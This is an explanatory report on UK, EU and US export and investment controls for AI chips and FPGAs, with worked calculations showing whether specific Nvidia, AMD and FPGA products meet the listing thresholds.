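# Export and investment controls on GPUs, FPGAs and AI accelerators in the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States

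## What is controlled, by whom, and why

Export controls on advanced chips require a company to get government permission before it sends certain processors, or the knowledge needed to make them, to another country. Investment controls let a government review, and sometimes block, the purchase of a stake in a firm, including one that designs such processors. The United Kingdom, the United States and member states of the European Union apply both. Controls on civilian goods with military uses go back to the Cold War, but the rules written for AI chips date from October 2022, when the United States restricted their sale to China. Governments have revised these rules repeatedly since, most recently in November 2026, and a further UK amendment is due on 1 December.

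### The chips

Graphics processing units (GPUs) were first designed to draw images on a screen. This requires repeating the same short calculation for millions of pixels, and most pixels can be calculated independently of their neighbours, so designers gave the chip thousands of small arithmetic units that run in parallel. A central processor has far fewer but more powerful cores, which suit long sequences of steps where each depends on the last.

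Neural networks rely on arithmetic that GPUs can do in parallel. A typical layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers by a large table of weights and adds up the products. Each number in the result is a separate sum, so a GPU's thousands of units can compute thousands of them at once. Training repeats this over huge amounts of data and adjusts the weights a little each time. An "AI accelerator" is any chip built or adapted for this matrix arithmetic. Data-centre GPUs are the most common type. Another is Google's tensor processing unit, which was designed around matrix multiplication from the start.

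A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) leaves the factory as a grid of small logic blocks joined by switchable wires. The buyer loads a file that sets what each block computes and how the wires connect them, and can load a different file years later. In a GPU, by contrast, the factory fixes the circuit, and software only chooses which operations it performs. For a given job, an FPGA is usually slower and more expensive than a chip made for that job alone. But it reacts after a very short, predictable delay and makes sense for small production runs, so it suits much military electronics, such as radar, radio jamming and guidance. Chip designers also use large FPGAs to try out a new processor before they pay a factory to make it. The control lists use the broader term "field programmable logic device".

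### The military case

Weapons designers simulate explosions, airflow and the behaviour of materials under stress. These simulations divide space into millions of cells and update every cell at each time step, which again requires many similar calculations at once. Intelligence agencies collect more satellite images and intercepted messages than their analysts can review, and trained neural networks can sort them.

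The newest argument concerns advanced AI itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, argues in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that enough computing power can train and run models that support military and intelligence work. Its examples are weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" because an executive order changed the term.) The argument rests on what the chips make possible and does not require proof that a particular buyer has done any of these things.

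British ministers gave a similar reason in their National Semiconductor Strategy of May 2023. It promised wider export controls to stop "hostile actors" from building harmful technology, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Expands Export Controls to Semiconductor and Other Emerging Technologies*. To protect human rights, UK licensing officials must also consider whether an export, such as surveillance chips or riot shields, might help a government repress its own people.

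The same accelerator can serve a weapons laboratory, a hospital or a film studio, which complicates all of these arguments. Inspecting the chip does not reveal its use, so governments list chips by technical performance and consider the buyer when someone applies for a licence. The controls therefore affect many civilian customers as well as military ones. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2026 rule exempts one civilian use from a new restriction. The exemption covers computing for the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies, on the ground that these do not pose the same threat.

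### The terms of export law

A dual-use item has both civil and military applications. It may be a physical product, software or "technology", which here means only the specific information required to develop, produce or use a controlled product. The detailed layout of a controlled processor could qualify as technology, but a sales brochure would not.

In the usual UK reading, "export" covers more than shipping goods. According to Global Sanctions, a reference site on trade restrictions, it includes carrying controlled technology abroad on a laptop, emailing it abroad, explaining it to someone overseas on a video call, or letting them download it. Using software through the cloud is generally not an export as long as no executable program leaves the country. An engineer abroad who rents time on a GPU in a British data centre may therefore receive neither a chip nor a program, which is why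 remote access has become a separate problem for lawmakers.

Re-export means sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another. It matters most in US law, which can still apply to an American chip after its first sale. The US rules also cover a "transfer (in-country)", a change of user or use within one foreign country. A dealer in Singapore may therefore need the US government's permission to sell a server containing American accelerators to another firm in Singapore.

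A control list sets out the items that need a licence, each under a code. In 3A501, the UK and EU entry for certain advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment and components, and the 501 places it in the "500 series", which originated in the diplomatic deadlock described below. Category 4 covers computers, so a bare processor and a server built around it can fall under different entries. The US list has the same ten categories but its own numbering for the last three digits, and its main AI chip entry is 3A090.

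Most goods appear on no control list but can still need a licence under an end-use control, which depends on the user or the purpose. An exporter of chips below every threshold therefore has to check who is buying them. The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the two main triggers: use in a programme for weapons of mass destruction, and military use in a destination under an arms embargo. In May 2022 the UK widened the second to cover police and security forces in those destinations, and anyone acting for them. Its customs authority stopped unlisted goods of all kinds on end-use grounds in 77 recorded cases in 2025.

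A licence is government permission to export, and may cover one shipment to one customer, repeated shipments by one exporter, or any exporter who meets published conditions. UK exporters made 14,849 applications for standard individual licences in 2025, across all goods. Export controls differ from sanctions, which target a named country, company or person. The UK's control list entries for chips apply to exports to any destination, and the licensing system separates low-risk from high-risk trade. The US chip rules do more of this sorting in the licence requirement itself, which varies by country.

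### Buying the company instead of the chip

A buyer who cannot import a chip might instead acquire the firm that designs it, along with its engineers and blueprints. Inbound investment screening addresses this. Investors in sensitive sectors must notify the government of certain deals and wait for clearance before completing them, and officials can often review other deals too. Outbound screening covers investment by a country's own investors in foreign chip firms. Governments worry that these investors bring contacts, expertise and credibility as well as money. The United States has gone furthest with outbound screening. Morrison Foerster notes that the EU's economic security strategy of June 2023 identified outward investment in advanced semiconductors and AI as a risk to assess.

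The British regulations that define the sectors in which investments must be notified refer in several places to export-control legislation. A new entry on a control list can therefore bring a chip designer's next funding round within the notification rules, even if the firm has never exported anything.

### Laws and authorities

| | Export law | Who grants licences | Inbound investment |
|---|---|---|---|
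| **UK** | Export Control Act 2002; Export Control Order 2008; assimilated Regulation 428/2009 | The business secretary, through the Export Control Joint Unit | National Security and Investment Act 2021; Investment Security Unit |
| **EU** | Regulation 2021/821 | National authorities, such as BAFA in Germany | National laws within an EU framework |
| **US** | Export Control Reform Act 2018; Export Administration Regulations | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) |

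The British arrangement has the most layers. The 2002 Act gives ministers their powers. The 2008 Order contains the military list, a supplementary national list of dual-use items, and the enforcement provisions. The main dual-use list is in an annex to Regulation 428/2009, an EU law that Britain kept after leaving the Union and now calls "assimilated". In Northern Ireland, the EU's current Regulation 2021/821 applies instead under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on the region's trade.

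The Export Control Joint Unit combines staff from the business department, the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. The Foreign Office assesses matters such as human rights and regional stability, and the Ministry of Defence assesses the risk to British and allied forces. The National Cyber Security Centre advises on applications involving sensitive computer technology, and HM Revenue and Customs enforces the rules. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, announced that the business department, then called the Department for Business and Trade, would become the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and that the Investment Security Unit would move there from the Cabinet Office. The move puts export licensing and investment screening under one department.

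In the EU, the European Commission updates a common control list, but each member state decides on its own exporters' licence applications and may add national controls. Member states also make the final decision on foreign investments in their territory.

Congress gave the US executive its current export powers in the 2018 Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and applies the detailed regulations, but its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury also chairs CFIUS, a committee of several departments that reviews foreign acquisitions and can refer a deal to the president, who may block it.

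### The Wassenaar Arrangement and its deadlock

Much of the three lists comes from international agreements. Groups of states negotiate common lists for nuclear, chemical, biological and missile-related goods, and each member copies the result into its own law. The Wassenaar Arrangement does this for conventional arms and most dual-use items, including electronics.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, the body through which Western states had restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, COCOM's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, when diplomats also wanted to ease Russia's access to high-technology markets. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* lists 42 participating states, including Russia, Ukraine, India, the United States, the United Kingdom and most EU members.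 China is not a member. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, and members cannot veto one another's individual exports, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. But a change to the common control list needs consensus, so any one member can block it.

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its veto against new entries for emerging technologies. The other members cannot simply expel Russia. According to an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024), a trade journal on export controls, Russia would not vote for its own expulsion, and it values its seat partly because it can veto proposals against its interests.

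The plenary of December 2025 agreed 40 changes, by the UK government's count. *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, a law firm's post republished by EMSNow, therefore overstates the paralysis when it describes progress as "effectively stalled". The chair's statement mentions lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, but not advanced computing chips. Progress is blocked only for some technologies, including those covered in this report.

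Governments responded by putting the blocked items on their own control lists. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Finland and Sweden all adopted national lists, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, and these could differ in wording, legal form and coverage. In September 2024 the United States introduced a framework for controls shared among like-minded states, which CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* treats as an early step towards a regime without Russia. The EU then collected the items its members supported into the 500 series of its common list, and the UK replaced its own national entries with a similar series.

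The workaround lets willing states act without Russia's consent, but a 500-series entry binds exporters only where a government has adopted it, and the British, European and American versions do not match exactly. The deadlock explains the European and British lists better than the American one, because BIS wrote its first AI chip controls on its own authority, with China in mind, without waiting for a Wassenaar vote.

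### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first controls on advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022 and a wider set in October 2023 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (UK government, 2024) added advanced chips to the UK's national list from 1 April 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement that BIS never enforced and said in May it would rescind. The EU's 500 series took effect on 15 November 2025 and the UK's on 16 December. In January 2026 BIS set conditions for licensing some chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). Its rule on remote access, which formally ended the Diffusion Rule, took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*,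 2026). An EU list update followed on 20 November. The UK's next amendment, which also revises its advanced computing entries, was due to take effect on 1 December, according to the official notice reproduced in *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026).

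## Working out whether an AI accelerator is listed

An exporter can usually work out whether a chip is listed from the maker's datasheet and a short calculation. The American, British and European lists all use the same measure of speed, total processing performance (TPP), but they set different thresholds. Whether a chip is on the American list also depends on its size and, for weaker chips, the market it was made for.

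### Total processing performance

Neural-network arithmetic repeats one small step, which engineers call a multiply-accumulate and write as D = A × B + C, where C is the running total so far. The UK government's *Dual-Use List* (2025) builds its definition of TPP on it:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

"MacTOPS" means the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because the industry conventionally counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Datasheets usually give speed in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or TFLOPS (the same for floating-point numbers), and these figures already include the 2. The bit length is the number of bits in each input to the multiplication. If the two inputs differ in length, the longer length is used.

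The formula includes the bit length because a chip can do more calculations per second on shorter numbers. Many accelerators run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Multiplying by the bit length cancels out this difference, so a maker gains nothing by advertising one number format instead of another.

Nvidia's H100 illustrates the calculation. The datasheet for the SXM version, which plugs into a server board, gives 3,958 TFLOPS at 8 bits "with sparsity". This figure assumes a network in which a programmer has set half the weights to zero in a regular pattern, so the chip can skip those multiplications and appear to run twice as fast. TPP counts only dense-matrix performance, without this shortcut, so the exporter halves the figure to 1,979 and multiplies by 8, which gives 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same result. At 64 bits, the format for scientific simulation, the chip reaches only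 67 TFLOPS, which gives 4,288. The highest result counts, so the H100's TPP is 15,832.

The British definition uses the highest speed that the maker claims in a manual or brochure, so no laboratory test is necessary. A start-up with no brochure yet can calculate the speed from its design. For example, a chip with 50,000 multiply-accumulate circuits for 8-bit numbers, each completing two billion steps a second, has a MacTOPS of 100 and a TPP of 2 × 100 × 8 = 1,600. This is the lowest TPP at which the American list can apply.

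Product names are a poor guide to TPP. The H100 for ordinary PCIe expansion slots has a TPP of about 12,100, well below the SXM version. The desktop RTX 5090 has a TPP of 6,704, while the laptop chip of the same name has about 3,650. Nvidia advertises both RTX 5090 chips in "AI TOPS", which are 4-bit figures with sparsity, so an exporter has to halve them and multiply by 4 to get the TPP. Multiplying the desktop card's 3,352 AI TOPS by 8 would give a figure four times too high.

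### Performance density

If the threshold were based on TPP alone, designers could get around it by selling the same computing power in smaller pieces. Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die, or piece of silicon, measuring 826 square millimetres. If a designer split it into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below the American threshold of 4,800, and a customer could put all three on one board.

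BIS closed this route in October 2023 by adding a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The A100's density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. Cutting the chip into three equal pieces divides both performance and area by three, so the density of each piece is still 6.04. The US list covers chips with a density of at least 5.92 and a TPP of at least 1,600, so it would cover all three pieces, which have a TPP of 1,664 each. Cutting the chip into four would reduce the TPP of each piece to 1,248, below the threshold, but the customer would have to buy and connect four times as many chips.

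A designer might instead try to lower the density by adding idle silicon. BIS anticipated this too, and counts as "applicable" area only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the raised or stacked kind that leading factories have used for about the last ten years. Adding cheap, older silicon to the package therefore does not help. The designer has to use expensive modern silicon, and a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs about 750 square millimetres of it to get below the next density threshold, 3.2. Nvidia did roughly this with the H20, a chip made for China that uses the H100's large die, of 814 square millimetres, with much of its computing power disabled.

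### The thresholds compared

| Control entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| **US 3A090.a** | 4,800 or more | Any |
| **US 3A090.a** | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| **US 3A090.b** | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| **US 3A090.b** | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |
| **UK and EU 3A501.a.16** (late 2025) | 6,000 or more | No test |

A chip is listed if it meets the criteria in any one row. Paragraph .a covers the most powerful and the densest chips, and .b covers a band of weaker ones for which American licensing is easier in some cases. The .b band is hard to design around. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need more than 3,000 square millimetres of modern silicon to get below a density of 1.6. A standard lithography machine can print dies of up to about 858 square millimetres, so the designer would have to join four dies.

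The American list has a carve-out for consumer products. Neither paragraph applies to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker did not design or market for data centres. For example, Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card, has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6, which puts it in 3A090.a. The RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card with the same basic die, has a higher TPP of about 2,560 and a density of 8.7, yet it falls outside the entry. The carve-out saves sellers of gaming cards a great deal of paperwork, but it makes the result depend on how a company markets its product, and buyers can still physically install gaming cards in a data centre.

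BIS also presumes that certain advanced logic chips from contract factories fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centres, unless the factory or packaging company can rebut this. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption for some designers.

The European and British test is much simpler. LexBlog's *European Commission Revises Dual Use List* (2025) includes 3A501.a.16 among the EU's additions of November 2025, and the UK adopted the same entry number a month later. But the entry has no density test, so an exporter could avoid it by splitting the processing power between smaller chips. Two linked chips with a TPP of 5,900 each would together have three-quarters of an H100's peak performance, and neither would fall under 3A501.a.16. The British and European governments would have to rely on end-use controls to stop such a shipment.

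### Memory, cards and servers

In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the American list as 3A090.c. Accelerators often spend more time waiting for data from memory than calculating, and HBM shortens the wait by stacking memory dies and placing the stack beside the processor. The entry covers any stack whose bandwidth divided by its area exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, delivers about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, which is more than 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS noted at the time that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

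3A090.c applies to high-bandwidth memory stacks sold separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged the stacks with a processor whose main function is computing, the exporter classifies the whole package by the processor's TPP and performance density. The control is aimed at the separate stacks that China's chip designers need to build their own accelerators. The UK's December 2025 version of 3A501 has no equivalent to 3A090.c.

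Most customers buy a card, a board with eight accelerators, or a complete server rather than a bare processor, and these products have their own entries in Category 4. The US entry, 4A090, covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a chip meeting the limits of 3A090.a or .b. The corresponding entry in the UK and the EU is 4A507. A single listed chip is enough to make the whole product listed. The British predecessor of 4A507 covered computers and assemblies containing "one or more" listed chips, with no minimum share of the product's value. Ten chips that each score 3,000 do not make a server listed, because the exporter tests each chip separately.

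The American list also has paragraphs ending in ".z". Many servers contain encryption features and would normally belong in Category 5, which covers information security. If such a server also contains an accelerator that meets the limits, the exporter classifies it under 5A002.z or 5A992.z, and the advanced-chip rules still apply. Without these paragraphs, the encryption classification could have taken the server out of the chip controls.

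### From chip-to-chip speed to TPP alone

The American test of October 2022 covered chips that had a processing score of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The test included transfer speed because developers train a large model on thousands of accelerators at once. These must constantly exchange partial results, and slow links leave the processors idle.

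Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, a version of the A100 for China that had the same processor but links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. In 2023 it did the same with the H100, whose links run at 900 gigabytes per second, and sold the result as the H800. Adding the connection to the host computer brings the total to about 464 for the A800 and about 528 for the H800. Both totals are below the threshold of 600, so the control did not cover either chip, even though Nvidia had not reduced their matrix arithmetic performance.

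A bandwidth condition is easy to design around because a maker can slow the links between chips without changing the processor. Customers can then recover part of the lost performance with software that makes the chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they calculate. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and reserved 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip for managing communication. BIS dropped the bandwidth condition in the October 2023 rule that introduced performance density.

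In April 2024, six months after the United States dropped its transfer-rate condition, the UK added one to its national list. The new entry, PL9013.a.4, required both a TPP of 6,000 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. The H800 therefore needed a licence under the American list but was not covered by the British one. The practical harm was probably small, since Nvidia made the chip for customers in China and few are likely to have passed through Britain.

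The entry changed in May 2025. Strong & Herd's *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), a summary by a trade consultancy, describes the revision as "administrative amendments to the Technical Parameters". In December the government deleted PL9013 and moved its contents to the main dual-use list, where the chip test became 3A501.a.16 (UK government, *NTE 2025/30*, 2025). The bandwidth condition had been removed by then, most likely in May, since the notice describes the December change as a move.

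The definition of bit length also changed between the 2024 and December 2025 versions, so the difference is more than administrative. In 2024 it meant the longest input or output of an operation, but now only the inputs to the multiplication count. Accelerators commonly multiply 8-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits. An exporter reading the 2024 text literally would have multiplied the A100's 624 TOPS by 32 instead of 8, giving 19,968. The H20 would have scored 9,472. Both chips have links fast enough to meet the old bandwidth condition, so the 2024 entry covered both on that reading. Neither reaches 6,000 under the current definition. The revision brought the H800 under the entry and may have removed the A100 and the H20 from it.

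Analogue chips may also no longer be listed. Some experimental accelerators calculate with continuously varying electrical signals or light instead of binary digits. The 2024 entry had a special formula for them, but 3A501.a.16 refers only to "digital processing units", which a purely analogue chip does not have.

### Seven chips

The speeds in this table come from Nvidia and AMD datasheets, converted to dense 8-bit figures where necessary. The entries are for the bare chip. For a card or server, 4A090 replaces 3A090 and 4A507 replaces 3A501.a.16.

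| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed (trillions of operations per second) | TPP | United States | UK and EU, lists of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia H20** | 296 | 2,368 | Below 3A090 | Below 3A501.a.16 |
| **Nvidia A100** | 624 | 4,992 | 3A090.a | Below 3A501.a.16 |
| **Nvidia RTX 5090** | 838 | 6,704 | 3A090.a | 3A501.a.16 |
| **Nvidia H100 SXM** | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3A090.a | 3A501.a.16 |
| **Nvidia H200 SXM** | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3A090.a | 3A501.a.16 |
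| **AMD MI325X** | 2,615 | 20,919 | 3A090.a | 3A501.a.16 |
| **Nvidia B200** | 4,500 | 36,000 | 3A090.a | 3A501.a.16 |

US licensing rules use the same scores. They set a TPP ceiling of 21,000 for chips that may qualify for sale to China, and a limit of 12,000,000 on the computing power a data centre can provide to Chinese companies.

The H200 and the H100 have identical scores, although the H200 is clearly the better chip. It has 141 gigabytes of memory against 80, and reads it about 40% faster, but TPP does not measure memory. This omission matters most for the H20. Its TPP is 15% of the H100's, but its memory is faster, at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. When a trained model writes an answer word by word, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic, so the H20 is far more useful for running models than its score suggests. Its density of 2.9 is also below 3.2, so 3A090 does not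 cover it. In April 2025 BIS acted outside the list, informing Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence for China.

The A100 scores 4,992, which is above the American threshold of 4,800 but below the British one of 6,000. However, one of the two examples that illustrate the threshold in the British list is wrong. The first, 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, correctly gives 6,000. The second, 300 trillion at 16 bits, gives only 4,800, and the figure should be 375 trillion. The American definition uses the same 16-bit example for its own threshold, so the British drafters probably copied it and forgot to change the number. The A100 reaches 312 trillion at 16 bits, which meets the faulty example but not the British threshold. The threshold ought to prevail, because it is in the entry itself and agrees with the formula.

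The instruction to add up all processing units is harder to apply. A GPU has specialised matrix circuits, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, and general-purpose arithmetic units that can also multiply and accumulate. The A100's general-purpose units reach 78 TFLOPS at 16 bits, equivalent to 1,248 points. Counting them would raise the chip's total from 4,992 to 6,240, which is over the British threshold.

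Makers normally count only the tensor cores, and American practice supports this. Adding the H20's general-purpose units would raise its TPP to 3,776 and its density to about 4.6, well inside 3A090.b. But Nvidia sold the chip to China without a licence until the letter of April 2025, and BIS would hardly have needed to send that letter if the list already covered the chip. On this reading, only the American list covers the A100. British officials may take a different view, so a company with a large consignment of A100s would be wise to ask the Export Control Joint Unit before shipping them.

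The RTX 5090 is listed in all three jurisdictions. Its performance figure of 6,704 exceeds the British and European threshold, as well as the 4,800 limit of the American exclusion for consumer chips. The United States has a licence exception for consumer chips above 4,800, subject to advance notice for some destinations, while 3A501.a.16 does not distinguish between consumer chips and those used in supercomputers. A shop in Manchester that posts a gaming PC with this card to a customer in Dubai is therefore exporting a listed item.

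The RTX 4090, a consumer card, has a TPP of about 5,285, so it falls under the American list but not the late-2025 British and European ones. For China, Nvidia made a slower RTX 5090 D with a TPP of about 4,750, 1% below the point at which the carve-out ends.

### The changes of November and December 2026

Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288 replaced the EU list on 20 November 2026. The new list covers more integrated circuits under 3A501, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the export-compliance software maker AEB. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the additions include electronic assemblies and advanced computing chips with one or more digital processing units.

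Neither account gives a new threshold. The phrase about digital processing units already appears in 3A501.a.16, and the American entry uses it for chips with a TPP as low as 1,600. The expansion could mean a lower TPP threshold, a density test like the American one, or a separate entry for another kind of chip. The H100, H200, MI325X, B200 and RTX 5090 very probably remain controlled, since the update adds chips to the list. For the A100, H20 and RTX 4090, a TPP below 6,000 is no longer enough to show that they are unlisted, and an exporter in the EU needs to check them against the wording of the new regulation.

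The British counterpart, the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2026 (SI 2026/1150), went before Parliament on 3 November, with the 1 December start date still "subject to parliamentary procedure". According to the notice reproduced by Mr. Sanctions, the changes on advanced computing stem from the UK's "wider international commitments". The Commission likewise mentioned additional commitments that EU members had accepted within the Wassenaar Arrangement. The UK and EU therefore probably worked from a common text, as they appear to have done in 2025, so the same three chips need checking in Britain.

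The EU list applies in Northern Ireland, so an exporter in Belfast had to use the expanded list from 20 November, while one in Liverpool could use the old version for at least another eleven days.

The American rule of 19 November mostly changes who needs a licence and still identifies the chips by 3A090 and 4A090. According to Morrison Foerster, it deletes one entry, 4E091, which the AI Diffusion Rule had created for the weights of certain advanced AI models.

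## Working out whether an FPGA is listed

An FPGA can be listed because of how much data it moves or what conditions it can survive. If it is on a circuit board, its amount of logic also counts. An exporter has to check the FPGA against every test, since meeting any one is enough for it to be listed. Total processing performance (TPP), the measure of AI speed that determines whether most accelerators are listed, rarely matters for an FPGA.

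### How the chip works and what armies do with it

The basic part of an FPGA is the lookup table, a tiny memory that acts as a logic circuit. A table with six inputs stores 64 answers, one for each combination of ones and zeros. Changing the stored answers turns the same table into part of an adder, a comparator or any other function of six signals. Large FPGAs have more than a million tables.

Data enters and leaves an FPGA through ordinary input/output pins and transceivers. The pins carry one signal each and connect the chip to nearby sensors, memory and other parts. Transceivers are much faster. Each packs many parallel signals into a single serial stream, which can exceed 28 gigabits per second in large recent chips.

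Radar needs both the logic and the connections. A modern radar may have hundreds of small antennas, and an FPGA can delay each antenna's signal by a slightly different amount before adding the signals together, which points the beam without moving the radar. Other signal-processing jobs, such as picking out an enemy's radio transmissions, also repeat simple operations on a continuous stream of data. In a missile, an FPGA can combine readings from gyroscopes, a satellite receiver and a target seeker within a fixed time on every cycle. Drones use smaller FPGAs for video, radio links and antennas that cancel jamming.

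Radar, mobile-phone masts and hospital scanners use the same chips for similar arithmetic. The file that turns an FPGA into a radar processor can be emailed months after the chip is shipped, so inspecting the shipment does not show what the chip will be used for. Under the British list, a chip that is "unalterably programmed" for a function in other equipment takes the control status of that equipment. An ordinary FPGA does not qualify, because the next owner can load a different file. A minority of FPGAs, known as "antifuse" FPGAs, can qualify because their connections are permanent once programmed.

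### Pins and transceivers

The long-standing Wassenaar entry, 3A001.a.7, has the same number and the same thresholds on the British, European and American lists. It covers a field programmable logic device that has either of the following:

- more than 700 single-ended digital input/outputs, meaning pins that can each carry a separate signal
- a total one-way transceiver rate of 500 gigabits per second or more, found by multiplying the peak rate of one transceiver by the number on the chip

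A chip with 32 transceivers running at 12.5 gigabits per second each has a total data rate of 400 gigabits per second and is not listed on this ground. At 16 gigabits per second each, the total would be 512 and the chip would be listed. The pin test uses the maximum number of connections available to the user.

An American list from 2001, which the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein keeps on his site cr.yp.to, used different criteria. It covered devices with more than 30,000 usable logic gates, a gate delay below 0.4 nanoseconds or a toggle frequency above 133 megahertz. Cheap FPGAs passed those limits long ago. Gate counts were also hard to compare, because an FPGA contains tables instead of gates and each maker converted between the two differently. Pins and transceivers, by contrast, are easy to count from a datasheet. The category has also become slightly narrower, since a correction in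 the Federal Register (2020) removed "Simple Programmable Logic Devices", the smallest kind, from the examples in the American entry.

Some newer chips combine an FPGA with converters that digitise radio signals, and 3A001.a.14 sets a separate test for these chips. AMD's Zynq RFSoC ZU28DR has eight 12-bit converters that each take about four billion samples a second. The limit at that resolution is one billion, so the chip is listed regardless of its pin count.

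### Radiation and temperature

Small FPGAs can be listed if their makers rate them for harsh conditions. Radiation is a particular problem for FPGAs because most store their wiring pattern in memory, and a single particle that flips a stored bit can change the circuit. Entry 3A001.a.1 covers chips designed or rated to withstand a total dose of 5,000 grays, roughly a thousand times the dose that would kill a person. It also covers chips that meet its thresholds for sudden bursts of radiation or for neutrons, both of which matter near a nuclear explosion. The United States also has a satellite entry, 9A515, which covers some space-grade chips rated for 1,000 grays or more.

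Entry 3A001.a.2 covers field programmable logic devices rated for use above 125°C, below −55°C or across the whole range between the two. Chips for civil cars and trains are exempt. An industrial-grade FPGA, typically rated from −40°C to 100°C, is not covered, but the military-grade version of the same design may be. The entry refers to the temperature of the surroundings, whereas FPGA datasheets usually give the temperature inside the chip, which is higher while the chip is running. The maker's classification is therefore a useful check.

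Both entries depend largely on the maker's rating, but a weapons factory can buy ordinary chips, cool them to −55°C and keep the ones that still work.

### Boards with a large amount of logic

The newer entry, 3A502.i, applies to electronic assemblies, modules and equipment, so it does not cover a loose chip. The EU added it in November 2025, according to LexBlog, and Britain added it in December 2025, according to the UK government's notice.

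The test adds up the inputs of all the lookup tables on the board, and the threshold is 1,800,000. The list gives the example of a board with two FPGAs, each with 150,000 six-input tables:

2 × 150,000 × 6 = 1,800,000

This board is just listed. Counting inputs instead of lookup tables makes different brands comparable, because AMD's main families use six-input tables while many Lattice chips use four-input ones.

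Marketing figures can lead an exporter to the wrong answer. AMD advertises its Kintex-7 480T as having 477,760 "logic cells", a notional unit for comparing chips. Multiplying that by six gives 2.87 million, well over the limit. But the chip has 298,600 lookup tables, which gives 1,791,600, so a board with one chip falls just short of the limit. A board with two is listed, even though neither chip is listed by itself under 3A001.a.7, since each has 400 pins and a transceiver total of 400 gigabits per second. A dealer could therefore sell the two chips loose without meeting either test, while a company that solders them to a board for the same customer would be exporting a listed item.

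The entry makes more sense as a control on processor prototyping than on missiles, because the number of lookup tables limits how large a processor engineers can copy onto a board. A missile has little room for such a board and rarely needs that much logic.

The entry also requires the FPGA to be "user configurable", meaning that a user can change the logic to set what the product does. A hospital scanner whose maker has locked its FPGAs should fall outside the entry, even if the total is above 1,800,000. The definition sets no standard for how strong the lock must be.

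The United States appears to have no equivalent of 3A502.i. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added semiconductor, quantum and additive manufacturing items to match controls in partner countries. Its new entries for electronic components covered amplifiers, cooling systems and chips that operate at extremely low temperatures, and none was based on the number of lookup tables.

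### A real board

AMD's VCU118 is an evaluation board that engineers use to develop networking equipment and test processor designs. It has one large FPGA, the Virtex UltraScale+ VU9P, onto which buyers load their own designs. The figures below come from AMD's datasheets.

| Test | VCU118 | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pins, 3A001.a.7.a** | 832 | More than 700 | Chip listed in the UK, EU and US |
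| **Transceivers, 3A001.a.7.b** | 52 × 28.21 = 1,467 Gb/s | 500 Gb/s | Chip listed in the UK, EU and US |
| **Lookup-table inputs, 3A502.i** | 1,182,240 × 6 = 7,093,440 | 1,800,000 | Board listed in the UK and EU |
| **TPP, 3A501.a.16 or 3A090** | Under 500 | 6,000 in the UK and EU (late 2025); 1,600 in the US | Not met |

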